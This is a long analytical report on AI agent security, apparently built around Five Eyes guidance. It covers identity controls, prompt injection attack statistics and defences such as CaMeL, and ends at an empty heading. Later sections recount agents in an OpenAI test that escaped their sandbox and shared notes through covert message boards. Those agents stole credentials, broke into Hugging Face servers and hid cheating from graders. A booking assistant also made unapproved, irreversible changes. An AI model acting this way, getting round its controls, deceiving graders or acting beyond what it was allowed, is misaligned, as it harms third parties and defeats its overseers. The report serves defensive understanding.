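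Short credential lifetimes offer only limited protection, though. Nine hundred requests are enough to empty a small customer database. An attacker who controls the agent, or steals the credential it uses to obtain new ones, can keep renewing access. Expiry mainly protects against an attacker who has only a copy of the short-lived credential.

Issuing short-lived credentials adds a modest amount of work for the organisation. If each credential lasts 15 minutes, an agent that runs all day needs 96, so 500 agents need 48,000 a day, or about one every two seconds. Changing older systems that accept only a fixed password or key takes more work.

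### What each identity control proves

The basic control is to give each agent its own cryptographic identity. The software that runs the agent holds a private key that it never shares, and a certificate links the matching public key to the agent's name. To prove the agent's identity, the software uses the private key to sign a fresh challenge from the other party, which checks the signature with the public key. If ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the logs which of them deleted a file, and cancelling the key stops all ten.

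Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) adds that each agent should have a named owner and an explicit purpose. However, agents with separate identities can still share credentials. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, a "blueprint" holds the credentials, while the individual agent identities hold the permissions. Compass Security points out that stealing a blueprint's credentials may therefore affect every agent under that blueprint.

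A trusted registry lists the agents an organisation has approved, with their keys and roles, and systems refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. The agencies also want organisations to compare the registry periodically with the agents actually running. This would reveal a forgotten test agent, or an entry for an agent that a department retired last year. A sub-agent may exist for only 40 seconds, so the harness would have to register each one automatically, with an early expiry and no more access than its parent.

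Mutual TLS authenticates the connection between two programs and protects their traffic from tampering. Web browsers use ordinary TLS, in which only the server proves its identity. Mutual TLS requires certificates from both sides, so a finance server and a procurement agent can verify each other before they exchange data. The agencies recommend it to ensure non-repudiation, which means that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. It isn't really the right tool for that, because it doesn't leave the recipient with a signed message to show an auditor.

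When the sender signs a command, any later change to its contents, such as the payee or the amount, makes the signature invalid. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a signed record of the user's authorisation to the contents of a transaction. If the agent signs its own payment orders, an attacker who tricks it into misusing its authority (making it a "confused deputy") can still get a valid signature on a fraudulent order. A signature that the buyer makes on a separate device gives much stronger protection. Each order also needs an expiry time and a number that the finance system will accept only once, or an attacker could submit a genuine order twice.

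With just-in-time credentials, an issuing service checks the agent's request and returns a short-lived credential for one action or resource. *AI Identity* describes a related arrangement in which a vault keeps the real credentials and gives callers only a reference to them, which leaves the agent with less to leak. The agencies also want agents to present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, so that a stolen token is useless without the private key.

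Attestation lets an agent prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Typically, a trusted part of the machine calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it, and another system compares it with the approved version's fingerprint. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE and its companion software SPIRE as one option for identifying agents. SPIRE can attest a running program, and SPIFFE provides the framework for issuing that program a cryptographic identity.

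Attestation can expose an attacker who has replaced the agent's code, but not one who has given the genuine agent a malicious document, because that leaves the code unchanged. Operators who rent a model over the internet usually can't attest the model itself, because it runs on the vendor's computers.

The ban on agents changing their own privileges has to be enforced outside the agent, since an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. The agent's account must lack the right to edit permissions, create a second account or start a sub-agent with wider access. The agencies mention expiry timers and recorded grant chains in the same sentence as the ban, which could be read literally as letting an agent raise its own privileges as long as the change expires and someone records it. They probably mean those conditions to apply only when an agent delegates work to another agent.

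None of these proofs shows that an action is a good idea, or even that the user wanted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about several types of credential. For example, proof that a caller holds the right key doesn't show that the task permits the action. In the procurement scenario, the agent was genuine throughout, so authenticating it more strongly would have changed little by itself.

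### Why permissions are hard to set in advance

Setting permissions is fairly easy for an agent that only books meeting rooms, but much harder when the agent chooses its own method. Booth and colleagues raise the question of how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but do not settle it.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every project the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. A narrower token would be enough for that, but the user's next request might be to fix some code, which requires write permission.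 The owner can grant broad access at the start, or grant narrow access and face constant requests for more.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on its plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing the same report, one that processes approved records locally and one that sends a larger set of data to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task doesn't require the extra ones. A system that grants whatever a plan needs will therefore approve an unnecessarily intrusive plan.

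Many models don't reliably choose a lower-privilege tool when one would suffice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. Six models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

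The researchers also made the low-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 cases, but did so after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 cases and after two in 35. The test is strict, since an engineer might also use a more powerful tool after two failures, and newer models may do better. Still, an attacker who can make a low-privilege tool fail may be able to push an agent towards a high-privilege one.

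Telling the agent how much privilege each tool has helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that this cut premature use of powerful tools by half to two thirds in the larger models. In most models, though, it mainly delayed the switch to those tools until the standard ones had failed. The paper concludes that such information can't replace enforcement.

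Parkinson and colleagues propose a middle course in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can gain more for a limited time, up to an outer boundary that its owner sets. Each temporary permission uses up part of a budget, and it uses up more as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the ability to send data out or change something. The system multiplies the amount deducted from the budget by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination the agent would have if the request were granted. The multiplier is 1.5 for one of the three properties and 3 for two, and the system refuses any request that would give the agent all three.

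The owner would then not have to predict every permission, because only the outer boundary and the forbidden combinations need to be right. The idea is still a proposal, and it leaves open whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. Operators can already get part of the benefit by issuing a separate credential for each task. For example, GitHub lets apps obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named projects.

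### Which controls are ready to use

The controls differ widely in maturity. The ratings below are rough and apply to an organisation that runs its agents on its own network or with a major cloud provider.

| Control | In ordinary IT | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An old rule that organisations follow poorly | Low for narrow tasks, high for open-ended ones |
| Separate identities and a registry | Standard for servers and other software | Moderate, because of sub-agents and agents that run on a user's own account |
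| Mutual TLS | Standard | Low within one organisation, higher between several |
| Short-lived and just-in-time credentials | Widely available | Low to moderate, depending on older systems |
| A policy check on every request | Available but unevenly used | Moderate to high, because someone must write detailed policies |
| Signed commands | Common in payments and software updates | High elsewhere, because the receiving system must verify them |
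| Attestation | Available on suitable hardware and cloud services | High, and it doesn't cover the model's behaviour |
| No changes to own privileges | An ordinary account setting | Low, if the agent has no administrator access |

NIST says that organisations can already issue tightly scoped credentials for agents, using established standards such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE. But organisations may not do so in practice. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 study that found excessive privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Those figures predate most agents, which suggests that organisations are adding agents to systems that already granted too many permissions.

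Delegation is the least mature area. No standard format exists for recording a chain in which a user authorises one agent, which authorises another. *AI Identity* reports that NIST's project and industry baselines treat this as a blocking gap for enterprises. The gap matters because a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it, according to a formal result described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). That review placed only two papers in its category for identity and delegation.

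Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes them to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. But the system then issues a token that grants general permission to send mail. The mail server can validate the token correctly and still let the agent send anything to anyone.

Commercial products have gaps too. Microsoft offers a preview feature that applies access policies to agent identities in Entra, but its documentation warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent unless the organisation sets such a policy. The agencies, by contrast, advise denying any agent that isn't on the registry.

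NIST's work on these problems is still at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper in February 2026, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" (short for "Super Intelligence") where the concept paper uses "AI". NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but in November it still described the laboratory demonstration as future work. It has not published the practice guide that would show organisations how to combine these controls.

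A separate NIST consultation on agent security drew similar responses. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting for agents. The Technology Policy Institute's review of the filings, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), lists agent identities with scoped credentials, and least privilege across tools, among the most common requests.

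Most organisations can start without waiting for NIST. They can often use products they already own to give each agent its own account, remove permissions it doesn't need and replace permanent keys with short-lived ones. Signed commands are worth the extra effort where an agent can move money. Attestation can usually wait until a company has fixed easier problems, such as an agent's password being kept in a text file.

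## Malicious inputs, outside components and failures that spread

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do but don't prevent hijacking. An attacker can hijack an agent without a stolen key by putting text where the agent will read it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that strong controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support that cautious wording. The best models now resist nearly all known attacks, but attackers who keep revising their text still succeed often.

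### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Before each step, the harness joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool results, such as an email or a web page, into one long sequence of text for the LLM. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight than a web page. But this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model strictly prevents text in an email from influencing its next action as a user's request would.

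Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the program's command separately from the text the user typed, so that the database never treats that text as a command. This fix doesn't work for an LLM, because it uses the same process to interpret an email it is summarising and to choose what to do next. Some instructions in documents are also legitimate, such as the steps in a manual that a user has asked an agent to follow.

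In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read later, and the user is usually the victim. Web searches are a common route because they bring strangers' text into the model's input.

The phishing email in the agencies' example is an indirect attack. Suppose the agent sorts a company's incoming mail and can open links and save files. The email contains text meant for the agent, perhaps in white on a white background so staff won't see it. The harness adds the email to the model's input, and the model responds with a request to download the malware. The harness carries out the request because the agent's account is allowed to save files.

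Ordinary phishing works only if an employee clicks on something, but this agent opens every message as part of its task. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a target because, as Anthropic points out, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

The victim of an indirect prompt injection may not notice anything wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

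### Tools, packages and messages

An agent chooses its tools by reading short descriptions, which the tools' makers usually write. The agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If two currency converters do the same job and the description of one calls it the most trusted on the market, the agent may prefer it for that reason alone. A malicious tool can also influence the model through the text it returns after the agent calls it. The agencies therefore recommend writing all descriptions in a standard, neutral format and checking tool responses for unsafe instructions.

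Attackers can also publish a malicious tool or agent under a name identical or similar to a legitimate one's, which the agencies call "squatting". A developer looking for a calendar connector might install the copy by mistake. The copy could work normally while sending the details of every meeting to the attacker, so ordinary testing might not reveal the problem.

Some tools and agents load new software packages while they run, so a security team that reviews a tool may never see the code it loads later. The agencies add that compromised components are very hard to detect in agentic systems because operators can see little of what happens inside them.

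The agencies use "data poisoning" to mean corrupting a model's training data, which can happen long before an operator buys the model and can bias its decisions. Operators have more control over the documents an agent consults while it works. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. A malicious document in a RAG store can affect every later task that retrieves it, whereas a malicious email may affect an agent only once.

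An attacker could read, alter, repeat or forge the messages that agents send each other. The guidance's appendix recommends checking each message for integrity and freshness, which catches altered and repeated messages. Neither check helps if an attacker has hijacked the genuine agent that sends the message.

In that case, the receiving agent has to judge whether a request makes sense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board. The board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

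### How one failure spreads

The agencies' scenario for structural risk involves planning agents that divide up a job, retrieval agents that look things up, and execution agents that act. A small flaw in how the system coordinates them makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand each other ambiguous subtasks. If each unfinished subtask produced three new ones, a single subtask would lead to 243 in the fifth round, each involving tool use and messages.

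The extra work strains the system until some requests fail. A retrieval agent that gets no answer should report the failure, but an LLM may instead produce a plausible answer, which the other agents accept as true. If a retrieval agent invents a stock level of 40, an execution agent has no obvious way to detect the error, since a genuine figure would look the same.

An agent then selects a malicious or misconfigured third-party tool. The agencies don't explain why a struggling system would do this, but the usual tool may have stopped responding. Yang and colleagues saw models similarly turn to higher-privilege tools after simpler ones failed. The tool returns harmful instructions that compromise another agent. Because the agents trust each other's messages, false information spreads and sensitive data in the RAG store is exposed.

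The first half of this scenario, the replanning and the invented answers, can happen without an attacker. These ordinary faults create the conditions in which a bad tool can do the most damage.

The scenario is hypothetical and requires several failures in sequence, so the operator has several chances to stop it. A cap on replanning would end the first stage, and requiring failed lookups to return an error would prevent many of the invented answers. If agents could use only approved tools, the malicious tool would probably never run.

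Even without an attacker, small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

*0.99^20 ≈ 0.82*

So nearly one in five tasks with 20 steps contains an error. With 50 steps, the chance of a faultless run falls to about 61%. If the operator checks each step and corrects four out of five errors, the chance of a faultless 20-step run rises to about 96%.

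The agencies suggest using redundant agents to check each other's outputs. This works best when the agents make different mistakes, but agents that use the same model and read the same documents will often make the same ones. Using different models gives only limited protection against attackers, because an attack that beats one model often works on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model.

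### What each defence does

Several of the recommended defences are meant to stop the model from following malicious text. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions, typically with the operator first, then the user, then text from tools and documents. Developers train the model to follow this order. The agencies also recommend that agents consider how trustworthy a data source is. The model applies these rules, so an attacker who confuses the model can defeat them.

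Input filters work outside the main model. Simple ones remove hidden text or suspicious links, while others use a second model to look for planted instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a combination of defenses for its Gemini models, including classifiers that look for malicious content, a filter that removes suspicious web addresses and a step that asks the user for confirmation. Filters can be updated without retraining the main model, but they can block legitimate text. If a filter wrongly flags one email in 200, a company that receives 2,000 a day will have to check ten by hand each day.

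The agencies recommend keeping an approved list of outside tools and their versions, and verifying it regularly. The version matters because an update can make a safe tool unsafe. An approved list is quite effective against look-alike tools, since the agent can't call a tool that isn't on it. It is less effective for tools that run on the supplier's servers, because the supplier can change the code without changing the version number.

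The agencies also refer buyers to two CISA documents on the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a piece of software. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in version 2.3 of a package that reads PDF files. An operator with SBOMs for its agents can search them and find the affected agents in minutes, instead of asking each vendor and waiting for a reply.

An SBOM has limited value against the other attacks in this section. It can show that an agent contains a certain package, but not whether the package is malicious, and it may miss anything the agent loads later. A conventional SBOM also omits the documents in a RAG store. The guidance's reading list includes a paper from a G7 working group on SBOMs for AI, but none of the 108 practices explains how an inventory should cover models, training data or tool descriptions.

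Other defences limit the damage from attacks that succeed. The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the email example, a Reader would open the messages but have no tools, and an Actuator would save files but never see the messages. This separation can still fail if the Reader passes on a free-text summary, because the summary may contain the malicious instruction. It's much safer for the Reader to fill in fixed fields, such as the sender, the date and one of six categories.

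Segmentation applies the same idea to networks. The operator places agents in separate zones and allows only the connections they need. This reduces the blast radius, the damage that one failure can cause. A hijacked email agent has no route to the payroll system, even if it obtains a payroll password. Operators have long experience with segmentation, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It is less useful if every zone connects to the same RAG store.

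Rate limits cap how many requests an agent can make or how long a task can run. They would interrupt the endless replanning in the scenario, as well as "sponge" attacks, in which an attacker sends inputs that use as much computing power as possible. They offer weak protection against a single harmful action, because one request is enough to delete a folder.

### How often attacks succeed

An attack that works only 1% of the time is still dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is:

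*1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63*

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are easy to attack and others very hard. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models, found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would predict success rates of 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The formula is a reasonable guide for a few attempts but overestimates the risk for many.

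Models have become much harder to fool with known attacks. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that an automated attack Google DeepMind tried in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition that year in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Indirect injection, which uses planted text, succeeded 27.1% of the time, nearly five times as often as direct injection, at 5.7%. These percentages must use a smaller base than all attempts, since the competition's 62,000 successes make up only 3.4% of 1.8 million, but they are still useful for comparing the two methods.

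Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most of them, an attack had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests the weakness isn't specific to one company's training.

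Gray Swan later turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Such scores can go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 5 in this kind of test, but Anthropic later reported 4.8% after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results.

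These benchmarks replay existing attacks, often written against other models. A determined attacker will revise the text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences this way and raised attack success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

Newer models are still vulnerable to this approach. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed attacks and then with attacks revised in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. The fixed attacks succeeded on a few per cent of tasks at most. The revised attacks succeeded on 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and at least 78.81% against each of the other five. Making an agent change something was harder than corrupting its answer. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 7.90% of tasks that required a change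 and 40.57% of those that required only a false or manipulated answer.

The most recent figures come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind study. The study uses 100 scenarios in which an agent does one job, such as booking a tutoring session, and an attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions because a model may refuse an obviously harmful request even when it has failed to notice that the request came from an attacker.

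The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make a total of 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10% and three open-weight models in 1% each. When Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon with 150 attempts, the weaker ones never succeeded, but another copy of Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios. As attackers get access to better models, a defence may stop working even if the agent hasn't changed.

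| Source | Fixed attacks | Attacks adapted to the target |
|---|---|---|
| *BrowseSafe++*, seven browser agents | 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks | 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks, with up to 64 attempts |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0%, with 15 attempts per scenario | 38 of 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts each |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini models | Under 1% for recent models on Gray Swan's attacks | 34 of 100 scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon, with up to 320 attempts |

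The gap is large in all three rows, but only the *BrowseSafe++* row uses the same tasks in both columns, so the other two can't show exactly how much adaptation adds.

Attacks that stay close to the user's own task are also hard to resist. A planted note might change the account number on an invoice the agent is already paying. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo, a common set of simulated office and banking tasks, to compare such "near-target" attacks with ones that pursue a fixed goal. On the first attempt, fixed-goal attacks succeeded at most 2.2% of the time against seven models. Near-target attacks that led to an incorrect result succeeded between 3.4% and 16.4% of the time. A filter that looks for out-of-place requests will probably miss many near-target attacks.

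Anthropic's tests give the clearest measure of how much filters help. It ran its strongest automated attacker with and without filters called "probes", which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Against Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker could keep trying, and it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios, compared with 38 without probes.

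The same test shows how one safeguard can weaken another. A separate filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the run without probes came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The filter also leaves part of users' work to a less capable model. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

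Results look better in browser tests. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten of 110 scenarios without extra safeguards and in none with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. But this test was easier than the coding one because the attackers had written the attack texts against an older model.

All these tests favour the attacker in some ways. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection with each attempt. Dziemian and colleagues likewise treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attacker can practise privately on the same model or a similar one and send only the text that worked, so the operator would see one email rather than 200 attempts.

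"Partially mitigate" is therefore a fair description of what input controls do. They are worth having because they stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder. But a 1% benchmark score isn't enough reason for an operator to give an agent access to payroll.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Dziemian's and Kurakin's teams both conclude that training the model isn't enough and that the system around it needs defences too. One approach is to design the system so that untrusted text never reaches the model that decides what to do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind.

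Suppose a user asks an agent to send the quarterly figures to the accountant named in the latest email from head office. In CaMeL, a "privileged" LLM sees only the user's request and writes a plan to find the email, extract the accountant's address, fetch the figures and send them. A second, "quarantined" LLM reads the email and returns the address, but can't use any tools. A conventional program then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

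If an attacker has altered the email, the quarantined LLM may return the attacker's address. The program records that the address came from an untrusted email and checks a policy before sending anything. A policy that allows financial figures to go only to addresses in the company directory would block the message. The attacker also can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, because the privileged LLM never reads the email.

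*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while performing comparably on the tasks. This result is less impressive now than it was in 2025, because ordinary models also resist almost all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The better argument for CaMeL is that its main protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so wording a malicious email more cleverly doesn't make it more likely to change the plan.

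CaMeL works well when the user's request contains enough information to plan the whole task. It works much less well for a request like "deal with whatever this customer asks", because the next step depends on the contents of the customer's untrusted email. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that is too loose will let the attacker's address through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of the Python programming language, with some features that make it hard to verify in advance where data can flow.

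CaMeL also can't ensure that the data is true. If an email contains a false sales figure, the quarantined LLM may repeat it and the user may believe it. This matters because false answers were the easier target in *BrowseSafe++*. The agencies' advice to confirm critical facts against several sources is more useful against false answers than any separation of roles.

The guidance doesn't mention CaMeL, but its advice to define explicit control flows and separate the Reader from the Actuator favours similar designs. Most organisations will have to wait for vendors to build such designs into their products. Until then, the owner of an email agent can get much of the benefit by removing its ability to download files or send messages. A malicious email could still distort the agent's summary, but it could no longer make the agent install anything.

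## Agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways

An agent can cause harm even when nobody has attacked it. It may follow its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this specification gaming and list it among the guidance's behaviour risks. In the months after publication, agents did much of what that category describes, mostly in safety tests but at least once in everyday use.

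### Faults with and without an attacker

The agencies' example of specification gaming is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. If updates require one five-minute reboot in a 30-day month of 43,200 minutes, they cut uptime from 100% to about 99.988%. When the designer measures only uptime and leaves out security, the agent scores better by skipping the reboot, even though the system then keeps flaws that attackers know about.

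Ambiguous instructions cause a different problem. If a manager asks an agent to "clear out the old customer records", the agent might delete records the manager wanted to archive. A clarifying question would prevent that, but it is less likely to help with the uptime agent, because its instruction was clear.

The agencies' examples of deceptive behaviour include agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down or conceal a vulnerability instead of reporting it. They also warn of evaluation awareness, in which an agent acts differently when it appears to be under evaluation. Developers optimise agents to do well on key tests, so a good result may show only how the agent behaves in tests.

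All of these faults can occur without an attacker, but the agencies put them in the same category as prompt injection and poisoned training data, which require one. Their scenario for the category also involves an attacker, so it poorly illustrates the other faults. In it, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own account can write to any file. This is another confused deputy, and checking the insider's authority would stop it. The same check wouldn't stop the uptime agent, because its instructions come from its rightful owner.

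Input filters don't help with the uptime agent either, since there is no hostile text to find. Least privilege helps in both cases, as long as the agents' accounts can't change the update settings or delete logs.

### How the agencies would find these faults

During training, software scores an agent's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agencies want developers to include security constraints in that score. For the uptime agent, a developer might use:

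*score = uptime − penalty × days a security update is overdue*

With a penalty of 0.1 percentage points a day, delaying an update by one day would lower the agent's score more than eight reboots would. But the agent could game this score too, for example by recording an update as installed when it isn't. The agencies therefore also recommend adversarial testing, in which developers look for such tricks.

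The Five Eyes guidance suggests training agents in simulations, where they can learn the consequences of their actions without doing real damage. It says developers should also test agents at several levels of autonomy, and vary when the test happens and whether other agents are present. An agent that behaves well when a person approves each step may not do so when it runs unsupervised overnight.

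In red teaming, testers act as attackers and look for loopholes. The agencies also briefly mention chaos testing, in which testers break parts of a system on purpose to see how it responds. Chaos testing deserves more attention, because missing files and unreachable targets preceded several of the 2026 incidents.

To detect goal drift, operators should compare an agent's active objectives with an approved version before it acts. If the approved goal is to keep a server running and patched, and the agent's plan covers only keeping it running, the check should raise an alarm. This check is much less useful when the goal stays the same and only the method is wrong. In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the agents were still trying to solve their assigned tasks when they broke into other organisations' systems.

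The agencies warn that evaluation results may change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. A study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows why the choice of scenario matters. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. This is reassuring about sabotage, but it is weak evidence of how a model will act when given a hacking task it can't solve.

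### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could get software packages from a shared internal service called Artifactory.

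The trouble began in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

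The agents were back on the internet the next day. They also started a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Several inferred that the answers to their tasks might be on Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there and posted them on the board. The next day, an agent uploaded a specially made dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential settings, including credentials. Agents were soon running their own commands on the company's systems. Within 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of those systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

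Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved only after a separate alert on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also accessed the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI later specified in a technical report that the agents had broken into an application that one of Modal's customers had left open without a login. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

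The agents did all this to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

Training had rewarded similar shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and got a positive score. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button to do it, so it gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

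This is specification gaming much as the agencies describe it. The models were also sometimes deceptive, altering their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The guidance is less helpful on cooperation between agents, because it discusses hidden channels as something a compromised agent might use, whereas these agents began cooperating without any attacker.

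In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate linked the incident to the guidance and stressed that OpenAI had deliberately disabled the usual safeguards.

### A place in a gym class

In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the guidance's warning about specification gaming to a case ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't reverse.

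The gym booking case did only minor harm, but it is closer than a hacking test to what most organisations will face, because it arose from an ordinary request. Booking a class looks like the kind of low-risk, non-sensitive task that the agencies recommend for agents. The risk came from what the booking system let the assistant do, so an assessment of the task alone would have missed it.

The directorate advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, especially actions that may affect others. Such a review would have helped the user notice the problem. But a gym can't depend on its customers' agents asking permission, so its server should have refused both changes.

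### Claude models on the open internet

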